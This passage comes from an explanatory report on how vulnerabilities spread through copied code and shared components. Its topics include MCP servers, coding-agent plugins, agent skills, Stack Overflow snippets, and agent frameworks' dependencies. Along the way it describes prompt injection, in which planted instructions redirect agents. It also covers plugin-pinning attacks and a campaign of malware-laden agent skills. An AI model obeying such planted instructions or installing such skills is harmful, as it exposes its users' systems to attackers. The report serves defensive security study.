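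Even a successful test would not have shown that MCP causes SSRF. The security company Bishop Fox describes the flaw in Microsoft's MarkItDown and in mcp-atlassian, which connects agents to Atlassian's workplace software, but notes that it has had its own entry in OWASP's guidance for years. SSRF also occurs in AI software without MCP. In September 2026, *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reported it in an SDK for adding AI features to websites built with Laravel, a PHP framework. The flaw was in the code that receives files from a chat page, not in Laravel's separate MCP package.

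To show that MCP makes the mistake more common, someone would have to compare MCP servers with other programs that fetch addresses on request. The rate might plausibly be higher because, as Syed's draft observes, MCP servers tend to trust the values they receive, assuming that a legitimate application has checked them. But a language model chose those values, possibly after reading text from a stranger.

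### Akamai's review and the surveys of exposed servers

Akamai used an automated tool, partly based on AI, to review how about 300 official MCP servers handled sign-in, permissions and commands to the systems behind them. It published flaws in three. The server for Apache Doris, a database, had an SQL injection flaw because its query function did not check one of its five inputs. The server for Apache Pinot, another database, let anyone who could reach it over HTTP run queries without signing in. A server for Alibaba's database service disclosed information about database structure to anyone with the same access. Apache issued a patch for Doris, and StarTree, which makes the Pinot server, added an option to require sign-in. Alibaba decided not to fix its server.

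Akamai had expected every server to have a basic level of security and was surprised that the specification left so much to developers. This is evidence of a shared omission, which looks different from a shared flaw because the developers of these three servers filled the same gap badly in different ways, with no code and often no CWE in common. The three are only 1% of the 300 servers reviewed, but Akamai calls them representative of a broader problem, so it may not have published everything it found. Most of the 300 had no published flaw, which shows that developers can follow the specification without writing an insecure server.

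Padilla's survey is the most carefully documented count. In four rounds between July 15 and July 24, 2026, he collected addresses from eleven sources and confirmed 640 working MCP servers on the public internet. He tested 414 of them and found 68 flaws that he judged worth reporting to the servers' maintainers. He found signs of SSRF in 29 servers and of command injection in 38. He left out STDIO servers because outsiders cannot reach them, so his results are not evidence for or against OX's.

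Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) had no OAuth, though some of them used fixed passwords or keys instead. On July 21, 106 of the 464 servers he confirmed that day (about 23%) offered tools without asking for any credentials. His method also raises the 91.8% figure, because he did not test servers that required sign-in before answering at all, and those were the most likely to have OAuth.

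At the time, the MCP specification treated OAuth as optional. The revision that made it compulsory came out four days after the last round of Padilla's survey, so repeating the survey could show how widely working servers adopt a change in the specification. The repeat would not cover all the same servers, because 193 of the 464 he confirmed on July 21 were gone three days later.

| Survey | Servers examined | Result |
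|---|---|---|
| Industry analysis cited in *MCP-38*, March 2026 | Not stated | Up to 30% open to SSRF |
| BlueRock, reported by Elusive Thoughts, May 2026 | More than 7,000 | 36.7% open to SSRF |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 on the public internet | 7% with signs of SSRF |
| Akamai, 2026 | About 300 official servers | Three published flaws, none of them SSRF |

The rates for SSRF differ by a factor of five. The surveys tested different populations in different ways, and a scanner that reads source code will flag risky code that a test of a running server cannot trigger. None of these rates can be taken as the rate for MCP servers in general.

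None of the surveys can establish how a flaw reached the servers that had it. Padilla removed duplicates by web address, so ten copies of one project at ten addresses would count as ten servers. The 29 servers he found with signs of SSRF might contain 29 separate mistakes or far fewer. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, October 2026) reports a survey with a similar ambiguity inside each server. It found more affected tools than flaws, so at least one flaw must have affected several tools.

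### One missing check in four coding agents

Coding agents share a weakness of their own in how they install plugins. Plugins are add-ons, often containing agent skills, that users get from online marketplaces. A marketplace can review a plugin and then pin it by recording the identifier of the exact version it reviewed. The agent should then install only that version, even if the plugin's owner later changes the code.

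On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR reported that version pinning for plugins failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they got it, which AIR called "a single mistake repeated across the industry". Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agents install different code, without any action by the user, while the pin still appeared to hold.

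All four of these coding agents, the most widely used, had the flaw. That makes the result more informative than Mohiuddin's five cases, provided that AIR chose the agents for their popularity and did not leave out others that passed. The cause is less clear. All four relied on Git, the version-control program that most developers use, and Git does not always interpret an identifier as its users expect. Separate teams could easily have made the same wrong assumption about it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Gemini CLI failed at a different step from the others, which suggests that Google's programmers wrote that part themselves. The other three failed in the same way. Testing their behaviour from outside cannot rule out copying, and Codex had taken other conventions from Claude Code.

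No change to an SDK or specification could fix all four agents. A marketplace could block one form of the attack by refusing plugins from certain hosting sites, but only a change to the agent restored the protection. The change is small, since the agent only has to compare the version it has with the one it requested. Anthropic and OpenAI had made the change by the time Constantin wrote, four days after AIR's report. Microsoft had not yet fixed Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

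### Running what the model wrote

The oldest of these shared designs, which dates from the first agent frameworks, is to run code that the model writes. Language models were bad at arithmetic, so in 2023 LangChain included a component that had the model write a calculation as code and then ran it. Anyone who could influence the model's output could make the component run other code too. This flaw is recorded as CVE-2023-29374. In 2025 another framework, Langroid, received a CVE for a similar design, in which the agent wrote an expression to analyse a table of data and the program evaluated it without adequate limits.

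Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers read the records and identified 41, about 1.4%, that an attacker could exploit only through the action of a language model. In 20 of these, the program ran code or an expression that the model had generated, and in another seven it ran a database query that the model had written. Just over half of the 41 had the highest severity rating.

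The study does not trace code from one framework to another, and the pattern could have arisen without copying. Several teams wanted their software to do things that a model could describe but not perform, and the obvious solution was to run the model's output. Ma and colleagues also asked AI coding agents to repair the flaws, and on average 72.3% of their patches either stopped the attack or kept the feature working, but not both. A programmer would have the same difficulty, because in this design the feature and the flaw are nearly the same thing. Developers have since made code execution an explicit feature of their agents instead of a hidden step in a calculator, and the security of those agents depends on what the code can access when it runs.

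In prompt injection, instructions planted in a web page, a file or a tool's description redirect the agent that reads them. Even agents that share no code are exposed to it, because a language model receives its developer's instructions and text from outside sources in the same form and cannot reliably tell them apart.

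## Earlier studies of cloned code and Stack Overflow snippets

Lumelsky could connect SGLang to vLLM because a programmer had left a credit at the top of a file. Many programmers copy code without leaving a credit, and nobody can compare millions of files by hand, so researchers use programs that search for similar code. They had been doing this for well over a decade before the first agent frameworks appeared. Many of their studies concern Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where programmers post short pieces of code, known as snippets.

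### Four types of code clone

Suppose the library's developer writes a function that adds up a borrower's unpaid fines:

```python
def total_fines(loans):
    total = 0
    for loan in loans:
        total = total + loan.fine
    return total
```

Researchers sort clones of such a function into four types, according to how far they differ from it.

| Type | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only spacing, layout or comments | A comment appears above the loop |
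| 2 | Names and fixed values as well | `total` becomes `amount`, and `loan.fine` becomes `item.price` |
| 3 | Whole lines as well | A new line skips any fine that a librarian has cancelled |
| 4 | All of the code, though it does the same job | `return sum(loan.fine for loan in loans)` |

The clone types describe how similar two pieces of code are, not why they are similar. A Type 4 clone is often not a copy, because two programmers with the same task may each write their own version. Even the first version is so ordinary that many people would write almost the same lines.

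The changes in Type 1 and Type 2 clones normally leave a security flaw intact. Type 3 clones are harder to judge because the one line that differs may be the fix.

### How programs find clones

The simplest way to find cloned code is to compare text, but this can miss a copy if even one variable has been renamed. Comparing every file with every other is also very slow. Lopes, in *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, calculated that doing this for 262 million JavaScript files, at ten milliseconds a comparison, would take about 21.8 million years. That figure counts each pair twice, but counting each pair once would still take about 10.9 million years.

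Fingerprints make the search for copied code fast. The program puts each file through a hash function, which turns any text into a short number, the file's fingerprint. Identical files always get the same number and different files almost never do, so the program only has to look for repeated numbers. It can also fingerprint short runs of lines to find a copied passage in an otherwise new file.

Token-based tools first break code into names, numbers and symbols. Some then replace every name with the same placeholder, which makes Type 2 clones identical. Others count the tokens and ignore their order. In the function above, `total` occurs four times and `loan` twice. Adding one line changes only a few of these counts, so a tool that looks for a large overlap in counts can find many Type 3 clones.

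Syntax-tree tools use a parser, the part of a compiler that works out the structure of code, to turn the function into a tree. The loop is one branch, and the addition is a smaller branch inside it. The tool then compares branches, often by their fingerprints, and can recognise the loop inside a much longer function. A related method records which instructions use the results of which others, so reordering unrelated lines makes no difference.

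None of these methods finds Type 4 clones reliably. Each also has a threshold for how similar two pieces of code must be to count as a match, and a looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more code that is similar by coincidence.

### Mistakes made while copying

*CP-Miner* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2004) was an early large search for copied code within a single program. It gave each statement in an operating system a number, ignoring the names in the statement, and searched for repeated sequences of numbers. The search allowed for gaps because programmers had inserted or changed one or two statements in about a third of the copied passages. In less than 20 minutes, it found about 190,000 copied passages in Linux and 150,000 in FreeBSD, another free operating system.

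A programmer who copies code usually has to rename some variables and may miss one, so the researchers then looked for these mistakes. If the new name appears everywhere in the copy except one place, the old name there is probably a mistake. Li and colleagues found 49 new bugs in Linux and 31 in FreeBSD, and the developers confirmed and fixed most of them.

In these cases the original code was correct and the programmer introduced the bug while adapting it, much as JPMorgan's programmers did with their fork of the AWS server. CP-Miner found about one such bug for every 4,000 copied passages. It did not look for passages that were already wrong when someone copied them, so this rate does not cover all harmful copying.

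In *Context-Based Detection of Clone-Related Bugs*, Jiang, Su and Chiu instead compared the code surrounding each copy. If one copy runs only after a check and the other runs without it, one of them may be wrong. The same comparison can help maintainers find copies that still need a repair.

### Duplicate files on GitHub

*DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) measured copying between 4.5 million GitHub projects that were not listed as forks. The projects contained 428 million files in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, of which only 85 million were distinct. At least 80% of the files therefore had an identical copy elsewhere in the collection.

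Much of this duplication is less alarming than it sounds. Only 6% of the JavaScript files were distinct, compared with 60% of the Java files, largely because many JavaScript programmers upload installed packages along with their own code. This kind of vendoring can put one popular package in thousands of projects. Lopes and colleagues did not look for flaws, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the copies were dangerous.

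"DéjàVu: A Map of Code Duplicates on GitHub" was meant to help researchers choose fair samples. It found that, even with forks excluded, between 9% and 31% of projects, depending on the language, shared at least 80% of their files with other projects. A survey that leaves out forks can therefore still count one flaw several times.

### Insecure snippets in Android apps

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known study of copied flaws. The researchers extracted 3,834 distinct snippets that used security functions, such as encryption, from Stack Overflow posts about Android. Two reviewers judged 1,360 of these by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained a classifier on the results, which labelled 1,161 of the 3,834 snippets (30%) insecure.

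They then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play for copies of the snippets. Apps are distributed in compiled form, so they translated apps and snippets into a common format and compared how the instructions in each depended on one another. They counted a match only if the similarity was at least 91% and the app's method contained the same fixed values and security functions as the snippet. About a quarter of the snippets were too incomplete to translate, so the search could not find copies of those.

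Of the apps, 200,672 (15.4%) contained at least one of the security-related snippets, and 97.9% of those contained an insecure one. Most of this result comes from a single insecure snippet, which appeared in 180,388 apps. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all apps.

When an app connects to a bank, a component of the app called a trust manager checks the certificate that the bank's server presents to prove its identity. That snippet supplies a trust manager whose methods are empty, so the app accepts any certificate. Someone who controls the network, for instance in a café, can then pose as the bank.

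The match is good evidence that these apps had the flaw, but poor evidence that their programmers copied it from Stack Overflow. The methods in this snippet are empty, so the researchers had no instructions to compare and matched the method names instead. Java requires every trust manager to use those names, so any app that switched off the check this way would have matched.

In this category too, more apps matched code in questions (182,659) than code in answers (22,040). People who ask for help usually post code they already have, so some of the matched code was probably in circulation before it was posted.

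Fischer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved where the code came from, since programmers might have taken it from a third site. They argued that Stack Overflow was the most likely source because it was the most popular such site and because developers had relied on it in a laboratory experiment by Acar and colleagues. The snippets found in the most apps also had more views. Copying could explain this, but so could many programmers having the same problem and some of them looking it up.

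### C++ answers that programmers credited

In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) started with GitHub files that link to a Stack Overflow post, because a link makes the code's origin much clearer. They found these files through a public archive of Stack Overflow that also lists GitHub files containing the address of a post. They collected 72,483 versions of snippets from the linked C++ answers, and 2,056 remained after they removed exact duplicates.

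Reviewers trained in secure C++ spent 868 hours reading them all. Their initial agreement score was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so a larger group discussed the cases and voted. The final count was 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers, about 5% of the distinct snippets.

The paper's abstract reports that 2,859 GitHub projects reused code from the 69 answers, and other researchers have repeated the figure. The body shows that 2,859 is the number of links from GitHub files to those answers. A programmer may link to an answer after taking only an idea from it, or after correcting the code. Verdi and colleagues searched the linked files for wording characteristic of each flaw and found 287 that seemed to contain it, a tenth of the links. Programmers had fixed the flaw in 34 of these files and left it in 253. The search was right for about 79%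 of the 296 files used to test it.

Their definition of a vulnerability was also broad. The most common label, applied to 187 of the matching files, was "bad coding practices", which covers code that suggests carelessness but may not be exploitable by itself.

The link makes this better evidence of copying than Fischer's matches, but relying on links misses anyone who copied code without giving credit. In a survey that Verdi and colleagues cite, 49% of Stack Overflow users had done so.

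### Corrections that did not reach the copies

Stack Overflow users can edit an answer years after it was posted, and sometimes they fix a flaw. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) investigated whether projects that had copied the old version adopted the change.

They took 1.5 million snippets in Java, C, Python and JavaScript, all at least ten lines long and edited at least once, and compared them with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. Their tool could find slightly altered copies in Java and C, but only exact copies in Python and JavaScript. They discarded any match where the project had the code before Stack Overflow did. When several snippets matched the same code, they chose the most likely source by rules such as similarity and popularity. On 315 passages whose programmers had credited an answer, these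 rules picked that answer 96.5% of the time.

About a quarter of the projects contained code that matched a snippet, and 2,109 had at least one outdated version. Jallow and colleagues also searched the projects' histories for cases where a programmer had later updated a copy to match the newer version on Stack Overflow, and found none.

In 43 projects, the missing edit fixed a vulnerability or another bug. One was Apache's Lucene-Solr, a widely used search engine. In January 2012, a programmer added code to it that matched a Stack Overflow answer on handling XML, a common data format. The code had a weakness that can let a doctored file expose confidential data. Years later a reader pointed this out, and someone corrected the answer in March 2021, but the project still had the old version when the researchers looked.

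In 17 of the 29 cases with a dated warning, the programmers could not have seen the warning when they added the code, because it appeared only afterward, almost three years later on average. In the other 12, the warning had already been up for more than a year on average.

Only 13 of the 43 projects credited Stack Overflow, so some of the others may have taken the same code from a tutorial. This uncertainty matters less than it does in Fischer's study, because a project that lacks a published correction needs it wherever the code came from. When Jallow and colleagues wrote to the maintainers, 33 of the 43 projects made the fix. Verdi and colleagues sent automated notices to 174 projects or files and got 15 replies, only two of which reported a fix. Jallow and colleagues had chosen popular projects and contacted many of the maintainers directly, which probably explains much of the difference.

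### Harmless, deliberate and unreachable copies

The same studies contain good evidence that most copying does little harm. The 43 projects are only 2% of those with outdated snippets. The rest appeared to have missed only changes to formatting, new features or small improvements. The researchers found security fixes by reading comments and edit notes, so they would have missed any flaw nobody had noticed. On the other hand, one of the 43 was a published copy of the source code of Mirai, a well-known piece of malware, where a bug matters little.

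Many copies are also deliberate. A package copied into a project stays the same until someone on the project changes it, whereas a new release of a dependency may break the program. Jallow and colleagues mention interviews in which web developers gave fear of such breakage as a reason for putting off library updates. Programmers who copy for this reason gain control but take on the work of following later fixes, which they may underestimate.

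A flawed snippet may also be somewhere that no attacker can reach. None of the 15 developers who replied to Verdi and colleagues disputed that the flaw existed, but eight left the code unchanged, saying their software would not be exposed online. The researchers called this a dangerous assumption because somebody may reuse the code elsewhere. A function that generates predictable "random" text is fine for naming files in a test program, but the next person to copy it may use it for passwords. None of these studies measured how many of the flawed copies an attacker could have exploited.

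### Stack Overflow since these studies

The findings also depend on when the data were collected. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six security studies with newer data and got significantly different results for four of them. The share of Python questions with at least one insecure answer had fallen from 18.1% to 4.9%, while the share of C and C++ posters who had posted a weak snippet had risen from 7.5% to 17.0%. Jallow and Bugiel attribute such differences to changes on the site, but for C and C++ they also used a newer scanner and had to replace part of the original method, so the tools may account for some of the rise. Fischer's labels remained mostly valid, as only nine of the 2,370 snippets that Jallow and Bugiel could trace had changed from insecure to secure by 2023.

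Since then, most programmers have stopped asking questions there. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives the number of new questions per month from the site's own data:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The data leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall was probably steeper. Questions were already declining before ChatGPT, but the timing suggests that AI assistants replaced much of what remained. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers in its annual survey who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

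A senior executive at the company replied in October that such figures measure how people reach knowledge, and that the knowledge itself has not disappeared (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). This point is fair but limited. People can still read and copy the old answers, including their flaws, and counts of new questions do not show how many people do.

But the old answers may now get fewer corrections. The fixes that Jallow and colleagues studied often began when a knowledgeable reader noticed a problem years later. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that the most highly rated ones were leaving at an accelerating rate.

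A match between a file and a Stack Overflow answer is also harder to interpret than it was in 2017. A programmer may have copied the answer, or an AI assistant may have learned the pattern from the site, whose owner licenses its archive to AI developers. Checking the dates does not help, because the answer is older than the file in both cases.

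## Measured copying among agent tools and skills

In 2026 several research teams looked for copying among agent tools, using methods developed for Android apps and GitHub projects. They found a great deal of it in both MCP servers, which are ordinary programs, and agent skills, which are mostly written instructions. However, the best-known percentages are easy to misread.

### Similar MCP servers

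Kim, Jiang and colleagues at Duke University collected 7,508 repositories of MCP servers and 1,353 repositories of skills from four online marketplaces for *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026). They removed the comments, the installed packages and the generated files, then scored pairs of repositories from 0 to 100 on two measures.

Jaccard similarity measures how much the vocabularies of two repositories overlap. The researchers divided the number of distinct tokens that both repositories contained by the number that at least one contained. If two repositories have 100 distinct tokens each and share 80, they have 120 between them and score 80/120, or 67%. Moving functions around doesn't affect the score, but renaming variables lowers it.

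The other measure uses ssdeep, a program that divides text into pieces and fingerprints each one. An edit changes only the fingerprints near it, whereas editing a single character completely changes an ordinary fingerprint. Two repositories score highly if they share long stretches of identical code.

Kim and colleagues left out pairs by the same developer, since people often reuse their own work and this says little about how code spreads between strangers. They then took 20 pairs from each band of scores and read the code. They called a pair a clone only if the two repositories shared code that did real work, such as handling sign-in or building requests. Standard start-up code from a framework did not count. These are the results for pairs of MCP repositories:

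| Score | Pairs (Jaccard) | Clones among 20 checked | Pairs (ssdeep) | Clones among 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 758 | 12 | 517 | 17 |
| 60–80 | 9,054 | 6 | 2,194 | 9 |
| 40–60 | 107,481 | 5 | 4,403 | 3 |
| 20–40 | 1,033,069 | 0 | 1,584 | 1 |
| 0–20 | 28,034,862 | 0 | 29,176,526 | 0 |

The study's headline result comes from the top row, where 60% of pairs with high Jaccard scores and 85% of pairs with high ssdeep scores were true clones. Each percentage is based on only 20 pairs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78% for Jaccard and from 64% to 95% for ssdeep.

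### What share of all MCP servers are clones?

The 60% and 85% do not mean that most MCP servers are copies. Kim and colleagues do not estimate that share, but they found 441 repositories in the highest-scoring pairs on Jaccard and 391 on ssdeep, which is 5.9% and 5.2% of the 7,508. Some of those pairs were false matches, so the share of repositories with a true clone in this top band must be somewhat lower.

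But the lower bands contain many more pairs, and some of those are clones too. If a quarter of the 107,481 pairs in the 40–60 band on Jaccard are clones, as the sample suggests, that band alone has about 27,000 clone pairs, compared with about 455 in the top band. Adding up the bands gives roughly 30,000 clone pairs on Jaccard and about 2,200 on ssdeep. Both estimates can be consistent with the samples, because a sample of 20 pairs is far too small to detect rare clones among the 29 million pairs that ssdeep scored below 20.

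Even a firm count of cloned pairs would not show what share of repositories is involved. A single family of 245 servers, all copies of one another, produces nearly 30,000 pairs and would make up about 3% of the collection. The same number of pairs spread thinly could involve almost every server. The study's totals are also slightly off, since 7,508 repositories can form only 28.2 million pairs and the table has 29.2 million. The data are compatible with cloning in anything from a few percent of servers to a large part of them, although Kim and colleagues call it "pervasive and severe".

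The researchers did not look for security flaws. They also did not check commit histories, so similar servers written by the same AI model could count as clones. Their tools score whole repositories, so they would also miss a small passage copied into a large project. For example, the one file that SGLang adapted from vLLM would hardly have changed either project's score.

### Clones in a skill registry

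In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 137,470 skills from SkillsMP, an online registry, using SkillReuse, a detector they built.

SkillReuse compares two skills' headers, prose, code and full text separately, then combines the similarity scores into a probability that the skills are clones. This catches copies in which someone rewrote only one part. In one pair, the second author moved all 26 code blocks to other files and replaced the instructions with links to them, but left the first author's name in the header. Comparing only the code would have shown no similarity between the two skills.

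At a strict setting, SkillReuse found 1.06 million clone pairs. These pairs included 66.8% of all skills, and 95.3% of them matched skills by different authors. Exact duplicates made up 14.6% of all skills, so most of the skills in these pairs, if they were copied, had been edited.

Some accounts collect other people's skills and republish them, which could inflate the figures. Zhu and colleagues removed the ten most prolific accounts and found that 56.1% of the remaining skills were still in a clone pair, so republishing does not explain most of the result.

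False matches are a more serious worry. About 98% of the pairs that SkillReuse flagged at the strict setting in the researchers' test set were true clones. But half the pairs in that set were clones, whereas SkillReuse flagged only about one in 4,700 of the five billion pairs it scored in the registry. If it wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, that would produce about 500,000 false matches, nearly half of all the pairs it flagged there. The test set had only 150 unrelated pairs, too few to reveal an error that rare. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that precision may differ in the registry.

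### Counting independent skills

Suppose a registry lists six skills for checking overdue library books. Skill B is an exact copy of skill A. Someone made C by adding a paragraph to A, and someone else made D by giving C new examples. E and F were written by people who had never seen the other skills.

There are six skills if we count listings and five after removing exact duplicates. Grouping the clones leaves three independent skills, because A, B, C and D form one family. A flaw in A's instructions could be in all four, so a researcher who found it in each of them would have found a single mistake that was copied three times.

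Grouping can also pull in tools that were written independently. D may have little in common with A by now and belongs to the family only through C. If the detector then links D to E because both mention loans and due dates, E joins the family too, and the count falls to two even though E's author copied nothing.

In the real registry, removing exact duplicates reduced 137,470 skills to 117,454, and grouping clones reduced them to 56,043. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the registry looks 2.45 times as large as it really is, and they call this estimate conservative. That is doubtful, because one group contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the registry. Nearly half of all skills are unlikely to be versions of a single one, and the researchers note that chains of matches can merge groups. The other groups average about three members. If the largest group is really many families of that size, the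 registry has about 77,000 independent skills and looks about 1.8 times as large as it really is.

Counting exact copies avoids this problem. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from public GitHub repositories in July 2026 and found 1,877,981 distinct ones, so about half the files were extra copies. That is less than the 80% that Lopes and colleagues found among ordinary code files, many of which were installed packages. *GitSkills* compares only the main instruction file, so two skills it treats as identical may have different scripts.

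### Why a match is only a reason to look

Zhu and colleagues also searched the registry for text associated with well-known weaknesses, such as SQL injection, hard-coded passwords and commands that give an outsider control of a machine, and found it in 938 skills. SkillReuse connected these to 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors, through 16,587 clone links. In 2,676 cases the related skill contained the same kind of text.

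The study's introduction describes those 2,676 as skills, but the results section counts them as links. They must be links, because the search covered the whole registry and found only 938 skills with any of these patterns, and several links can lead to the same skill. At least 5,438 of the 6,376 related skills therefore had no such text. If both checks used the same patterns, the clone links also found no matching skill that the original search had missed. The links would be more useful for a mistake that no text search can recognise, such as a bad instruction in prose. Once a person has found it in one skill, the list of clones shows which other skills to check.

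Matching text isn't necessarily a flaw. Many of these skills teach agents to test websites for weaknesses, and a skill about SQL injection has to include examples of it. A password in a skill may be a made-up example. Somebody has to read the skill to find out whether an agent would do anything dangerous with the text.

A skill can closely resemble a malicious one and still be harmless. In January 2026, a campaign known as ClawHavoc placed more than 1,200 malicious skills in the skill market of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. Zhu and colleagues found 22 skills in their collection that installed the campaign's malware. Other skills were almost identical to these, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.96, but only three clone links led to a copy that also had the malware. The attackers had apparently taken useful skills and added an installation command, so most of the close relatives of a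 malicious skill were harmless. A registry that deleted every clone would have removed many harmless skills.

A skill without a match may still be unsafe, since SkillReuse reads only the main file and a dangerous command may be in a separate script.

### Who copied from whom

Similarity alone does not show which of two skills came first. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the dated commit histories of the files in GitSkills to reconstruct 2,193,119 adoptions (occasions when a repository acquired a skill).

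Seddik looked for commits that added at least ten skills at once. If a single repository already had at least half of them, he recorded it as the source. Such bulk copying was far more common than adopting skills one at a time, so developers mostly take whole catalogues, including skills they may never have read. A few repositories were the source of almost all the copies. One web design skill reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copying. But 64.2% of repositories shared no skills with any other.

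Seddik's method dates copies reliably but is less reliable at identifying their sources. Some installation programs record where and when they got a skill, and he compared his results with 1,534 of these records. His dates were within a week of the recorded date in 94.6% of cases, but he named the recorded source in only 26.7%, because his method tends to credit a large catalogue that had the same skills. He therefore treats the results as evidence of how skills are distributed, not of who wrote them. The results are still enough to find the repositories that matter most, since a flaw in a popular catalogue spreads whether or not its owner wrote the skill.

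GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, are a poor guide to which repositories high-risk skills spread from. Seddik ranked repositories using only data from before April 1, 2026, and then examined what happened afterwards. Reviewing the 100 repositories his model ranked highest and removing their high-risk skills would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of such skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 with the most stars. Seddik counts a skill as high-risk if it includes programs, gives an agent permission in advance to use tools, or tells it to do something risky, so many of these skills may be sound. They also reached fewer repositories than skills given the label at random would have.

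### What copiers change

Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, studied skills that developers had added to their own projects. They excluded skill collections and repositories with fewer than ten stars. Only 16% of the 23,199 skills matched one in the skills.sh registry, compared with Zhu's 66.8%. One reason is that much of the copying takes place in the collections Gao and colleagues excluded. They also counted only links to a registered skill of the same name, whereas Zhu's figure includes any two similar skills.

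They then focused on 2,462 reused skills for software work. Developers had copied 1,841 of them (75%) almost word for word, and 53% of the 2,462 never changed after that. Of the unchanged copies, 40.2% had missed at least one later update to the original. Seddik's larger study found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit to their source. Neither figure shows how many of the missed edits were security fixes.

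Some changes make copies harder to trace. Of 188 altered copies that Gao and colleagues read, 17.6% had changes to the information about origin and distribution, often because the developer had removed the licence or the author's name. An investigator who relies on credits would miss copies that had lost them.

*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined what people changed after forking six popular skill repositories. The repositories had 67,264 forks, but about 90% of these received no additions more than five minutes after they were created. This is a good reason to be cautious about figures such as Trend Micro's 5,000 copies of one MCP server. In the remaining forks, the researchers identified 1,126 sets of changes to existing skills, 62% of them from a single repository.

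In 18.6% of these, the developer had added text that matched a list of security-sensitive patterns, most often a mention of passwords or other credentials. Most matches were in prose, where tools that inspect only code would miss them. But the patterns were designed for source code, and a sentence telling an agent never to open a password file could match as easily as one telling it to open one. Wu and colleagues treat the matches as places to review. Seddik compared such changes with the exact version each developer had copied and found that most of the added lines reworded sensitive instructions that were already there.

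### Do the agents themselves share code?

All these studies measure add-ons to agents. A flaw in the scaffold could be worse, because the scaffold runs every tool. The best available evidence on scaffolds is the comparison of eleven coding agents by Barbaste and colleagues.

The agents' main loops appear to have been written separately. OpenAI's Codex CLI has an elaborate loop written in Rust, while Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program, does the same job in about 100 lines of Python. The agents also respond differently when a model keeps repeating the same tool call. Gemini CLI stops after five identical calls, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three. Codex CLI and Pi, a deliberately small agent, do not check for repetition. If the programmers had copied one another's loops, these rules would probably be more similar.

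The agents' programming languages also limit how much code their developers could have copied from one another. Five of the agents are written mainly in Python, five in TypeScript and one in Rust, so in 35 of the 55 possible pairs a programmer would have had to translate the code.

Barbaste and colleagues did find shared wording. Several of OpenCode's prompts contain the same rule about emoji as Claude Code's prompt, and its default prompt also repeats early Claude Code phrasing about how to refuse a request. An agent follows its prompt, so a careless instruction could spread through copied prompts even between agents written in different programming languages. Three of the eleven agents also use the same package, LiteLLM, to communicate with models.

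Other coding agents do share code. Barbaste and colleagues list several that they did not study in detail, including Alibaba's Qwen Code, which is a fork of Gemini CLI, and a family of forks of Cline, an agent for code editors. Any flaw in Gemini CLI when Alibaba forked it would also have been in Qwen Code until someone removed it. Barbaste and colleagues chose their eleven agents for variety, and Rombaut removed agents that shared a core codebase. These choices were sensible for comparing designs, but they made copying less likely to appear in either sample.

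Nobody appears to have published a census of copied code in agent frameworks or scaffolds, so the proportion that contain code from one another is unknown. The evidence for copying at this level consists of known forks and individual cases. A census would need to compare single files or functions and check their commit dates.

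## Shared dependencies in agent frameworks

Three of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues compared use the same package, LiteLLM, to communicate with models. Each project lists LiteLLM as a dependency, which a package manager downloads from a public registry. In March 2026 attackers published two LiteLLM releases containing malicious code, and a project that accepted the newest release could install one without anyone on the project deciding to.

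A flaw in a shared dependency, unlike one in copied code, needs to be fixed only once, and the maintainers publish the fix as a new release. But automatic installation spreads flaws as well as fixes, usually to people who have never read the package's code.

### Direct and transitive dependencies

Suppose the library's developer lists two packages for the loans agent, an agent framework and a database connector. These are the agent's direct dependencies. The framework has its own list, which might include a package for web requests, and that package might need another for checking certificates. These further packages are the agent's transitive dependencies. The developer may never have heard of them, but they usually run with the same permissions as the rest of the program.

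An entry in the list can name one exact version, called pinning, or accept a range, such as version 2.0 or newer. With a range, the package manager normally takes the newest version that fits, so two people who install the agent a week apart may get different code. To prevent this, the developer can keep a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including the transitive ones. However, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) noted in *Small World with High Risks* that when a maintainer fixes a flaw, the project keeps installing the old version until someone updates the lock file.

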